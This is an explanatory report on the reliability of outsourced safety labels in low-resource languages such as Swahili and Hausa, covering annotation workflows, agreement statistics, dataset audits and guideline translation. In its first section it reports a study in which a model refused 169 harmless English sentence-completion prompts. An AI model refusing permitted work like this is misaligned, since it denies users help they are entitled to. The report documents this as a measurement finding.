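# Reliability of Outsourced Safety Labels in Low-Resource Languages

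## How safety labels are made and how their reliability is measured

A safety label is a recorded human judgment that a company uses to make an AI system or an online platform safer. A harm label records whether a text falls into a harmful category such as hate speech or self-harm. A preference label records which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. Companies use harm labels to train safety classifiers, models that detect harmful text. A classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs is also called a guard model. Companies use preference labels to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its further training.

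The people who assign the labels, called raters or annotators, often work for a vendor rather than for the AI developer. The vendor recruits, trains and manages them, sometimes through subcontractors. English has a large pool of raters and many older labelled datasets, but both are scarce in low-resource languages, which have little digital text. The guidelines are usually first written in English, and the developer may have nobody on staff who can read the posts being labelled.

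English labels alone may not fill the gap. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave 4,900 English prompts and their machine translations into Swahili to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. The prompts were harmless sentence completions, so the refusals were mistakes. The result suggests that the model had learned to react to English wording more than to meaning, but it does not show that Swahili speakers encounter more harm.

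### One Swahili post, from collection to training set

Suppose a platform wants a hate-speech classifier for Swahili, and one of the posts it collects calls the supporters of a rival party dogs. Two sources describe the stages such a post passes through. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) collects advice from more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) describes the construction of hate-speech datasets in 15 African languages, including Swahili. Neither work documents a commercial safety contract. The Bloomberg guide describes good practice rather than usual practice, and the AfriHate researchers recruited raters without a vendor.

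The way a project collects posts affects its mix of labels. Twitter's interface could not select posts in Swahili, so Muhammad and colleagues relied on search terms, including 24 hateful and 12 abusive Swahili keywords. They also added Swahili posts from three older datasets and had raters relabel them. Of the 21,092 Swahili posts in the finished dataset, 3,974 are labelled hate, 7,708 abusive and 9,410 neutral. More than half are therefore labelled hate or abusive, but this share is a result of the search terms and older datasets and does not estimate how common such posts are among Swahili speakers.

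The client writes the guidelines. Tseng and colleagues advise putting one person in charge of them, illustrating every label with examples, and running a short pilot in which several people label the same items. In AfriHate, raters labelled each post as hate, abusive/offensive or neutral, with a further option for posts in the wrong language. For hate, they also recorded the target as ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. Because politics is a listed target, the post about the rival party's supporters probably counts as hate. The same insult aimed at one politician would more likely count as abusive, and a rater has to keep this distinction in mind across thousands of posts.

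Next the vendor trains the raters. The Bloomberg guide recommends using the written guidelines as the main training material. A long-serving vendor may also keep its own notes for new staff, which the guide says the client should check. After training, several raters label each post without consulting one another, because discussion would spoil the comparison between their labels. AfriHate used five Swahili raters and assigned three to each post. The researchers had to find and train native speakers because crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific could not supply raters for African languages.

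A checker then inspects some of the work. Tseng and colleagues describe three methods:

- Gold items are posts with an answer that the project managers have fixed in advance. They should make up at least 5% of the work and look like everything else in the queue.
- In targeted review, the checker reads the posts on which raters disagreed, plus some on which they agreed.
- In random review, the checker reads a sample from every rater.

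All three methods need someone who knows the language at least as well as the raters do. AfriHate appointed a native speaker as lead for each language. A client without Swahili speakers has to hire that person too, possibly from the same vendor.

Finally, the project merges the raters' votes into one label by majority. If two raters call a post hate and one calls it abusive, the post enters the dataset as hate. The dissenting vote is lost unless the project keeps the individual labels, as AfriHate did. Of the Swahili posts, 14,760 were used for training and the rest for tuning and testing.

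Preference labels are made in much the same way. The rater reads a Swahili prompt and picks the better of two model answers, under guidelines that may ask for helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness at once. In the method behind ChatGPT, people rank a model's outputs, the rankings train a reward model, and the reward model guides further training (summarised in Lai, Ngo and colleagues, *ChatGPT Beyond English*, 2023). These labels are harder to check because a gold item needs a pair in which one answer is plainly better, and such pairs reveal little about how a rater handles close calls.

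### Which languages count as low-resource

Researchers often classify how well-resourced a language is by its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. Lai and colleagues called a language high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium from 0.1% to 1%, low from 0.01% to 0.1%, and extremely low below that. Safety researchers have since tended to merge the two lowest tiers. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) report that MultiJail, a test set of harmful prompts in several languages, and a 2026 follow-up both set the low-resource threshold at 0.1%. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same threshold.

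Swahili is far below the border by this measure, although it has over 100 million speakers. Lai and colleagues put its share at 0.0077%, and Zhang and colleagues give a more recent figure of about 0.01%, compared with 42.6% for English. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) puts Yoruba even lower, at 0.0009%, and French at 4.52%.

Other measures place Swahili in the middle. A taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues sorts languages into six classes, from 0 (almost no resources) to 5 (English, French), by counting Wikipedia pages and labelled datasets. Swahili is in class 2. Adelani (2025), in *Natural language processing for African languages*, argues that Wikipedia is a poor guide to how much text exists and re-sorts the languages by the size of a filtered web corpus. This moves Swahili, with 3,190 megabytes, up to class 3, while Hausa, with 420, stays in class 2.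 Onuoha and colleagues also treat Swahili as mid-resource, because a developer looking for safety data will find more datasets, and more varied ones, for Swahili than for Hausa. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found Swahili tied with Telugu as the most studied language in its sample of papers on low-resource languages.

However, Swahili is well supplied with text only compared with other African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) ranks it third among them by Wikipedia articles and fourth by documents in FineWeb2, a large multilingual web corpus. All African languages together make up less than 0.5% of that corpus.

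Classification near the 0.1% line is also uncertain. Bengali, with 272 million speakers and a share of 0.093% in the count by Lai and colleagues, falls just below it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* lists Bengali as both medium-resource and low-resource in the same appendix. More important for labelling, none of these measures counts raters. A language can have plenty of web text but very few people whom a vendor could train, test and replace.

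### Five ways to measure agreement

The usual test of labels is to give several raters the same posts and see how often they match. Researchers call the result inter-annotator agreement. Percent agreement is the simplest version:

Pₒ = posts on which both raters chose the same label / all posts

Two raters who both answer "safe" nearly every time will match nearly every time, even if neither reads the posts. Most statistics therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce, Pₑ, and rescale the remainder:

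(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The formulas below are standard and differ mainly in how they define "chance". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) set out most of them.

- Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Here Pₑ = Σⱼ p₁ⱼ p₂ⱼ, where p₁ⱼ is the share of posts to which the first rater gave label j, and p₂ⱼ is the second rater's share.
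- Fleiss' kappa covers any fixed number of raters per post, n. The agreement on post i is Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where nᵢⱼ is the number of raters who chose label j. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all posts. Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all labels, from all raters together, that are j.
- Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. It works when raters have skipped some posts, which is normal in large projects, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others.
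- Randolph's free-marginal kappa sets Pₑ = 1/k, where k is the number of labels on offer, however often the raters used each one.

The post about the rival party received two votes for hate and one for abusive, so the Fleiss formula gives Pᵢ = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 1/3. One of the three pairs of raters agrees.

Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even when two raters label everything, though James describes them as equivalent in that case. Alpha pools the two raters' label frequencies, as Fleiss' kappa does, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate, so the two values differ, usually only slightly, when one rater is stricter than the other.

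### The same 1,000 posts, scored five ways

Two raters label 1,000 posts as harmful or safe. Both call 20 posts harmful and both call 900 safe. Each rater also flags 40 posts that the other calls safe. They match on 920 posts, so percent agreement is 92%.

Each rater flags 60 posts in all, or 6%. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. For Randolph's kappa, chance agreement is 0.5 because there are two labels, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

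| Statistic | What stands for chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own label frequencies | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Both raters' frequencies, pooled | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled frequencies, with a small-sample correction | 0.29 |
| Randolph's kappa | Every label equally likely | 0.84 |

The raters and posts are the same in every row. Figures from different statistics cannot be ranked against each other, so a dataset with a Randolph's kappa of 0.75 may well have less consistent labels than one with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45. This matters because projects report different statistics (AfriHate, for example, reports Randolph's kappa).

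The better measure depends on the use. In this example, only a third of the posts flagged by one rater were also flagged by the other (20 of 60). For a team building a classifier to catch harmful posts, that low overlap is alarming, and Cohen's kappa (0.29) reflects it much better than Randolph's kappa (0.84). The argument for Randolph's kappa is that nobody told the raters how many posts to flag, so their own label frequencies are a strange basis for estimating chance agreement. Cohen's kappa can also fall sharply when a label is rare. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators used one tag so rarely that they agreed on 98.99% of items and still had a kappa of nearly zero.

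Even values of the same statistic are hard to compare across datasets. Suppose the two raters again match on 920 of 1,000 posts, but now both call 460 harmful and both call 460 safe. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.84. A project that collects many harmful posts by searching for keywords can therefore report a higher kappa than one that samples at random, even if the raters are equally careful. Readers need the full table of the raters' choices to tell whether a difference in kappa reflects the mix of posts or how well the raters agree.

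The problem is milder for preference labels. If the software shuffles the two answers, each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 0.5 and Cohen's and Randolph's kappas are nearly equal. Raters who agree on 75% of pairs score about 0.5 on either measure.

### Thresholds

Many papers judge their coefficient against a fixed scale. The statisticians Landis and Koch published the best-known one in 1977 and admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which documents a software package, applies similar bands to alpha: up to 0.2 is slight agreement, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher near-perfect. It adds that the right threshold may depend on context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural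 Language Inference Dataset* reports average kappas of 0.34 and 0.29, both well below that 0.6 threshold, but describes that range as often acceptable for non-sensitive applications.

These cut-offs are not based on any measurement of how much harm a wrong label does. James notes that they are not universally accepted and that some researchers would instead repeat the labelling and compare the two rounds. James also recommends confidence intervals. For the 1,000 posts, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.40 around the kappa of 0.29, which ranges from "slight" to the top of "fair". Many low-resource datasets will have far fewer doubly labelled posts.

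For rich annotations such as free text, where alpha is calculated from how much answers differ, it can also give the same score to datasets with very different levels of agreement. In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) constructed one dataset with low agreement and one with high agreement, and alpha was 0.33 for both.

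### Consistent labels and correct labels

Agreement statistics measure whether raters give consistent labels (reliability), not whether the labels are right (validity). Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, if the guidelines tell raters to flag every post that contains a word from a list, the raters will agree almost perfectly but miss every threat that avoids the listed words. James points out more generally that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

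Disagreement gives some information about validity. When two raters split on a post that has one correct label, one of them must be wrong, so the 80 split decisions in the example imply at least 80 errors among 2,000 labels, or 4%. But the table does not show which labels are wrong. If all 100 posts that either rater flagged are harmful, each rater missed 40 of them. If only the 20 that both flagged are harmful, two thirds of each rater's flags are false alarms. Those two sets of labels would produce very different classifiers, yet every agreement statistic is identical. The table also sets no upper limit on the number of errors, since both raters may have misread the same posts.

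Testing validity requires an outside standard, such as gold items or a panel of expert judges, and the test is only as good as that standard. If the gold answers are translations from English, or if the checker shares the raters' blind spots, a high gold score shows little more than that raters match the answer key.

### Noise, shared error and disagreement over values

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and those that careful, competent judges would give. Its effect on training and majority voting depends on its pattern as well as its amount.

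Random noise affects every post with the same probability, whatever its content, as when a rater misclicks on 5% of posts. Class-dependent noise affects some true labels more than others. Suppose 60 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and a hurried rater who leans towards "safe" misses 24 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other posts, about 1%. The overall error rate is only 3.3%, even though the rater has missed 40% of the harmful posts the project set out to find.

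Item-dependent noise varies with the post. Sarcasm, coded insults, dialect and mixed languages make errors more likely. Adelani mentions Sheng, an African urban creole that blends Swahili and English. A rater with flawless standard Swahili could label news comments well but posts in Sheng badly, and the rater's average accuracy across both would not show the difference.

An error is shared when several raters make the same mistake on the same post. The safeguards described above don't catch shared errors. Suppose each of three raters is wrong on 10% of posts in a two-label task. A majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of posts if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they all err on the same posts, and in that case the raters agree perfectly. Raters can share errors because they follow the same mistranslated guideline, had the same trainer, or come from the same region. Muhammad and colleagues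 give the example of the Hausa word *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Three northern raters might all label a southern insult as neutral. Shared errors are more likely in small rater pools, since a vendor with five raters in a language may have hired them in one city and trained them together.

Raters sometimes disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. Two people can understand a post the same way, know whom it targets, and still differ on whether mocking a religious leader is hateful. Muhammad and colleagues call hate speech a subjective task and published each rater's labels partly for that reason. James reports that several researchers now keep the full distribution of votes instead of a single winning label. When careful, competent raters would disagree, there is no single correct label to measure a recorded label against, and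 a majority vote only records the more common opinion among the people the vendor happened to hire.

In practice, rater errors are hard to distinguish from disagreements over values. A client may settle a question of values by policy, for instance by ruling that mockery of religious leaders is allowed. A rater who flags it anyway has misapplied the guidelines, however reasonable the underlying view. Telling the two apart requires asking raters why they chose a label, because merged votes do not record their reasons.

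## What published agreement figures and dataset audits show

Most public safety datasets do not report how often their raters disagreed in each language. Onuoha and colleagues found this in an August 2026 audit of 21 resources that a developer might use for safety work in Hausa, Swahili or French. Because the care taken over a dataset can vary by language, they assessed seven Hausa, ten Swahili and eight French slices separately. One auditor per slice filled in 31 fields, such as where the texts came from, who labelled them, how many items the slice contains and whether the source paper gives an agreement figure for it. The auditors checked claims against the paper's tables and, where they could, against the released files.

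Only six of the 25 slices had an agreement figure for their own language. The auditors excluded averages over a whole multilingual collection, which can hide low agreement in one language. They also excluded agreement between a human and an AI judge, the only kind reported for one Hausa test set. Two of the six figures are for Hausa, 0.75 in AfriHate and 0.66 in AfriSenti, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. Three are for Swahili: 0.13, 0.55 and a value that rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds of labelling. The French figure is about 0.47. The two highest figures are therefore for Hausa, which has the least data of the three languages, and the lowest is for Swahili.

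This ranking is less informative than it seems. AfriSenti's labels record whether a tweet is positive or negative, so only one of the two Hausa figures measures agreement on harm labels. Both Hausa figures are Randolph's kappas, while the French one is a Krippendorff's alpha. The Swahili figure of 0.13 comes from a set of Kenyan posts, of which only 8% are entirely in Swahili, 52% are entirely in English, and the rest mix the two.

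Scarce data does not explain the missing figures either. The auditors found agreement figures for one of eight slices in French, a high-resource language, compared with two of seven in Hausa and three of ten in Swahili. One large French resource has no human harm labels and uses an automated toxicity score instead.

For some serious harms, there are no labels to measure. The auditors found no text originally written in Hausa or Swahili with labels for self-harm or sexual content, and no self-harm labels for Hausa even in translation. In other cases, outsiders cannot recheck the labels because data is missing. One Hausa test set has 300 items online, although its paper describes 986, and the repository for another Nigerian dataset contains none of the 17,150 labelled tweets advertised there.

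Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that they never had two auditors assess the same slices independently, a weakness of the kind their audit criticises. This matters most for their severity grades, which run from "none" to "severe" and depend on judgment, and less for their count of published agreement figures, which anyone can repeat from the papers.

### Four Swahili datasets from one pool of tweets

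Swahili has more slices in the audit than French, partly because researchers have relabelled the same tweets several times. AfriHate's Swahili slice draws on three older datasets: AfriSenti, the election-misinformation set PolitiKweli, and a Kenyan hate-speech set by Ombui and colleagues. In 2024 Onyango, Obuhuma and Wanzare merged the same three sources into a political hate-speech dataset of 101,014 items. A developer who treats AfriSenti, PolitiKweli, AfriHate and the Onyango dataset as separate resources counts many tweets more than once. According to Onuoha and colleagues, counting the Onyango items as new would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of labelled Swahili.

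AfriHate and the Onyango dataset draw on the same sources, and Onyango and Wanzare worked on both projects, so their similar agreement figures (0.55 for AfriHate and a final 0.552 for the Onyango dataset) don't independently confirm each other. If a classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on the other, some of the test tweets may also be in its training data.

Onuoha and colleagues point out that relabelling tweets under several schemes could show how much a harm judgment depends on the scheme and how much on the text. Comparing the two projects' hate labels for the same tweet would also test whether separate projects assign the same label, which agreement within a single project cannot show.

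### Agreement left unmeasured to spare raters

Some researchers deliberately leave agreement unmeasured because measuring it requires a second or third person to read each abusive post. The team behind one Hausa dataset of offensive posts limited this repeated exposure to protect its raters. Onuoha and colleagues consider the reason legitimate, but note that the overall effect is that languages with the fewest raters get the least checking.

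AfriHate had three Hausa raters and needed three labels per tweet, so each rater had to read all 6,644 tweets in the finished dataset. Its five Swahili raters labelled an average of about 12,700 tweets each. An English project could spread the same work over hundreds of people.

A project can estimate agreement from a sample. For each language in *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) generated about 5,000 test sentences with an AI model and had three raters check 100 of them. A sample of that size gives an imprecise estimate, but it would be enough to distinguish a kappa near 0.1 from one near 0.7.

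### The figures side by side

Several datasets outside the audit, or only partly covered by it, also report agreement. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents XTREMESPEECH, which was built with fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. It leaves out neutral posts, and raters graded the rest as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. SEAHateCheck's main test set consists of template-based sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) labels posts for online violence against women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. In *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), raters decided whether YouTube comments refer to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. *Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* contains 6,451 mostly Kenyan posts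 labelled as neutral, offensive or hate speech, much as in AfriHate.

| Dataset | Language or country | Raters per item | Statistic | Value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | 15 African languages | 3 or 4 | Randolph's kappa | 0.46 to 0.81 | Muhammad and colleagues |
| AfriHate | Hausa | 3 | Randolph's kappa | 0.75 | Muhammad and colleagues |
| AfriHate | Swahili | 3 | Randolph's kappa | 0.55 | Muhammad and colleagues |
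| Kiswahili Hate speech dataset | Swahili | 3 | Randolph's kappa | 0.72 | *Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* |
| Onyango et al. | Swahili, some mixed with English | – | Kappa | 0.435, then 0.552 | Onuoha and colleagues |
| XTREMESPEECH, severity | Kenya | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | Onuoha and colleagues |
| ALTO, broad type of harm | Swahili | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | Zhang and colleagues |
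| ALTO, broad type of harm | African French | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ALTO, broad type of harm | Levantine Arabic | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.54 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GENDIS, final label | India | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | Koch and colleagues |
| GENDIS, final label | Kenya | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.72 | Koch and colleagues |
| GENDIS, final label | Nigeria | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | Koch and colleagues |
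| SEAHateCheck | Four Southeast Asian languages | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.85 | Ng and colleagues |

Most of these figures come from academic or civil-society projects that chose their raters with care. XTREMESPEECH used independent fact-checkers, ALTO used women who belonged to or worked with local civil-society organisations, and SEAHateCheck used native speakers with linguistics training. The figures are therefore a poor guide to agreement among commercial raters, who might agree less because they work faster and know the topic less well, or more if the vendor trains them to match one another. None of the datasets in the table contains preference labels, so the figures don't measure how consistently raters choose between two chatbot answers.

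The published figures do not show that low agreement is specific to low-resource languages. Maronikolakis and colleagues cite alphas of 0.18 to 0.29 for a German hate-speech dataset, and the ALTO paper cites 0.34 to 0.46 for an English one.

### Which posts the raters see

How a project selects posts can change agreement considerably. Muhammad and colleagues added a screening step for eight of AfriHate's languages because a pilot had produced very uneven numbers of hateful, abusive and neutral tweets. Raters first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and several raters then labelled those tweets.

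| AfriHate languages | Raters in the whole pool | Randolph's kappa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-selection | 3 each, except Igbo with 6 | Kinyarwanda 0.81, Zulu 0.81, Igbo 0.80, Hausa 0.75, Twi 0.75, Nigerian Pidgin 0.65, Xhosa 0.62, Moroccan Arabic 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Without pre-selection | 4 to 11 | Algerian Arabic 0.68, Yoruba 0.68, Amharic 0.63, Oromo 0.63, Swahili 0.55, Somali 0.46, Tigrinya 0.46 | 0.58 |

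Muhammad and colleagues suggest that pre-selection explains the high values for Hausa and Zulu. The averages fit that explanation, but the pre-selected languages also had much smaller pools of raters, and the two effects cannot be separated in the AfriHate figures. Three people who trained together and read every tweet may agree more than eleven who take turns, whatever the tweets are like. Pre-selection also did not leave only obvious abuse, since 60% of the finished Hausa dataset is neutral.

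SEAHateCheck's agreement figure of 0.85 is the highest in the comparison, and its sentences are the easiest to judge. Ng and colleagues translated 655 English templates into each language, filled the blanks with the names of local groups, and designed each sentence to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. The raters labelled 16,415 sentences, about six per template in each language, so one easy template can raise the agreement figure through several sentences. Even so, 17% of the sentences failed the final check, which required all three raters to choose the intended label and find the wording natural. The 0.85 shows that trained native speakers can apply a hate-speech definition consistently to clear cases, but not that they would agree on sarcastic or ambiguous posts.

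ALTO's sampling, by contrast, may have lowered its alphas, which were about 0.5. After the first batches, a model selected many of the posts it was least certain about, so that the team could build a useful dataset from few labels. Those posts are probably harder for people to label than ordinary posts, too. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers only on posts where the raters had agreed at least on the broad type of harm or an expert had settled the disagreement, which removed 30% of the 3,022 posts.

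In an Indian dataset of fact-checks, agreement varied widely between websites even though the same two people rated the articles using the same guidelines. For *Factorization of Fact-Checks for Low Resource Indian Languages*, Singhal, Shah and Kumaraguru (2021) hired the two raters to read English articles from ten fact-checking websites and pick out those that had found a claim to be false. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on one site to 1.00 on another. Some of the highest values are Gwet's AC rather than Cohen's kappa, because the researchers switched statistics for about 1,000 articles on which the raters almost always agreed. The low values still show that the raters' apparent reliability depended on which website's articles they were reading.

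### Class balance, number of labels and choice of statistic

AfriHate's published class counts allow a rough conversion from Randolph's kappa to Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for how often raters use each label. With three labels, a Randolph's kappa of 0.75 means 1/3 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 83%, of rater pairs agreed. The table below uses each label's share of the finished dataset to estimate how often raters chose it.

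| AfriHate slice | Randolph's kappa | Rater pairs that agreed | Most common label | Approximate Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 0.81 | 87% | Neutral, 49% | 0.80 |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 83% | Neutral, 60% | 0.68 |
| Twi | 0.75 | 83% | Abusive, 84% | 0.40 |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 70% | Neutral, 45% | 0.53 |

Hausa and Twi have the same published agreement value, but the Twi raters had less room to disagree because 84% of the tweets were abusive. After conversion to Fleiss' kappa, Twi falls from well above Swahili to below it. Individual votes tend to be more evenly split between categories than majority labels, so Twi's true Fleiss' kappa is probably higher than 0.40, but most of its apparent lead over Swahili would still disappear.

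The conversion also narrows the largest gap among the Swahili figures, between XTREMESPEECH and AfriHate, from 0.42 to 0.22. In the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, 65% of passages are derogatory, 20% exclusionary and 15% dangerous. If both raters used the labels in those proportions, a Cohen's kappa of 0.13 corresponds to agreement on about 56% of passages and a Randolph's kappa of about 0.33, still well below AfriHate's 0.55. Choosing between Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha matters much less: Koch and colleagues calculated both for GENDIS, and the two never differ by more than 0.02.

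The number of labels affects agreement scores in two ways. With Randolph's kappa, each additional label lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a higher score. If 70% of rater pairs agree, kappa is 0.40 with two labels, 0.55 with three and 0.60 with four. More labels also give raters more ways to disagree. In Nigeria, GENDIS raters reached an alpha of 0.54 on whether a comment refers to gender, but 0.47 when the type of reference also counted.

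Another reason agreement is lower for XTREMESPEECH is that it leaves out neutral posts, which makes the task harder. AfriHate raters could agree by recognising harmless tweets, whereas XTREMESPEECH raters had to grade posts that someone had already judged to be extreme.

### Poor raters or categories they do not share

Onuoha and colleagues argue that the categories behind the Kenyan agreement figure of 0.13 probably do not match distinctions that the community makes, because trained local fact-checkers could not agree on whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. A client might instead conclude from such a low figure that the raters were careless or badly trained. Onuoha and colleagues add that agreement is highest in datasets whose categories came from the language community.

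Across the four countries in XTREMESPEECH, Cohen's kappa was 0.69 for which group a passage targets and only 0.23 for how severe it is. General carelessness does not fit this pattern, because careless raters should do badly on every question. Agreement among the English fact-check raters depended heavily on the website, so they are also hard to describe as simply good or bad.

The audit's explanation has some support. Maronikolakis and colleagues discussed disagreements with their two Kenyan raters, who differed over whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin are minorities. One rater said they are, because most other groups are pitted against them. The other disagreed because they are the country's two most populous ethnic groups and are well represented in positions of power. Both raters knew the country well, but the available labels did not fit the case. The team added a new label, "large ethnic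 group", and had the affected passages relabelled.

However, that dispute was about targets, on which raters mostly agreed, so it does not explain their disagreement about severity. The fact-checkers had also helped to design the labelling scheme, so it was not simply imposed on them. Other evidence counts against the audit's broader claim about community-made categories. AfriHate used the same three labels in all 15 languages and still reached 0.81 in two of them. SEAHateCheck reached 0.85 with templates translated from English, although its clear-cut sentences make that a weak test.

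Some of the disagreement in XTREMESPEECH may have arisen because the second rater had less context than the first. The first rater found each passage online and could often see who had posted it and where, while the second saw only the text. A passage counted as dangerous only if it met five conditions, including that the speaker had a high degree of influence over the audience. Across the four countries, the raters agreed on 78% of derogatory passages but only 19% of dangerous ones. Dangerous passages were also the rarest, which would lower that percentage in any case. Still, showing the second rater the original post might have raised agreement without any change to the categories or the raters.

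Some disagreement comes from gaps in the guidelines. In ALTO, meetings after the first two batches revealed that the guidelines did not properly cover posts that insult men with slurs for women. The team decided that such posts refer to gender but usually do not count as violence against women, and raters relabelled earlier posts under the new rule. The rise in agreement from 0.435 to 0.552 in the Onyango dataset may reflect similar improvements. Or the raters may have learned to anticipate one another's choices, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

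*Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* reports an agreement of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for Swahili in AfriHate, using the same statistic and nearly the same three labels. Its three raters had backgrounds in linguistics or communication and completed a two-day training session and a pilot on 500 posts. AfriHate had more Swahili raters and a different mix of posts. Any of these differences could explain the higher figure, but it shows that agreement on Swahili posts can exceed about 0.5, so the language itself does not seem to be the obstacle.

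GENDIS allows a more direct comparison, because panels of three raters in India, Kenya and Nigeria used the same guidelines. In Nigeria, no two raters agreed on the type of reference in 306 of 1,623 gender-related comments (19%), compared with 1% in India and 3% in Kenya. Koch and colleagues attribute many such cases to real ambiguity. For example, the Igbo phrase *nwanyi oma* ("good woman") can sound like plain description to one rater and praise to another.

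Ambiguity probably does not fully explain the low agreement in Nigeria, though. The guidelines told raters to treat any comment containing words such as "he" or "she" as related to gender. This mechanical rule leaves little room for cultural disagreement, yet the Nigerian alpha on this first question was only 0.54, compared with about 0.8 in the other two countries. Language may also have contributed, because the Nigerian raters reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but Nigerian Pidgin appeared in 18% of the comments and Igbo in 7%. Misapplied rules, unfamiliar languages and real ambiguity probably all lowered the Nigerian figure, and alpha does not separate their effects.

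A repeat test could help separate these causes. If raters relabelled some posts a few weeks later, careless raters would often contradict themselves, while raters with a stable but different view would give the same answer twice.

### Shared errors and languages with one rater

High agreement can also hide a lack of language skills. The Indian panel in GENDIS had the highest alpha of the three panels, 0.77. Its members reported knowing English, Hindi and Bengali and had only partial familiarity with other Indian languages, but 11% of the comments contained Tamil and 3% Telugu. The guidelines told raters to use a translation tool for comments they were not confident they understood. If all three raters pasted a Tamil comment into the same tool and it missed an insult, they would probably all label the comment as harmless, and their shared error would count as agreement in the alpha calculation.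 Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the panels did not cover every language and that translation may have lost some nuance. They do not report how often raters used a tool, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Disagreement between raters can't be measured in a language that has only one. Singhal and colleagues hired two raters each for Hindi and English but could not find enough language professionals for the other languages in their dataset, which include Tamil, Telugu, Assamese and Burmese, so one person rated the articles in each. The single-rater languages account for 8,222 of the 22,435 articles, or 37%. Only the Hindi and English raters could compare their answers and discuss the differences.

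Two professionals doing this task had an agreement score below 0.5 on five of the ten English-language websites. Raters in Tamil and Assamese worked alone, so if they found their articles just as difficult, the dataset would contain their mistakes, with no second rating to help identify them.

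## What happens when guidelines cross languages

If the guidelines mean something slightly different in Swahili than in English, careful raters can follow them exactly and still produce labels the client did not want. Raters following the same guidelines can all make the same error, so high agreement between them does not show that the labels are correct.

### How a guideline changes in translation

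Some guideline categories have no equivalent in the language they are being translated into. In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) wanted crowdworkers to judge how much agency a sentence gives its subject, meaning how active and in control the person seems. Their translators found no single word for "agency" in Russian, Chinese or French, so they combined other words to define it. Other terms are difficult because they have several meanings. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Greek word *αδελφή*, which can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also an anti-gay slur. Raters will flag posts about nuns if a guideline simply lists the word as a slur, but they may miss the insult if the guideline leaves it out.

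A severity scale can shift even when every word on it has a translation. XTREMESPEECH, for example, graded posts as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Suppose a translator's word for "derogatory" is milder in everyday use than the English one. Raters may then use it only for mild insults and label harsher ones "exclusionary". The labels would stay in the right order but cover different posts. A client who removes all posts labelled exclusionary or dangerous would remove more in that language than in English, while appearing to apply the same rule.

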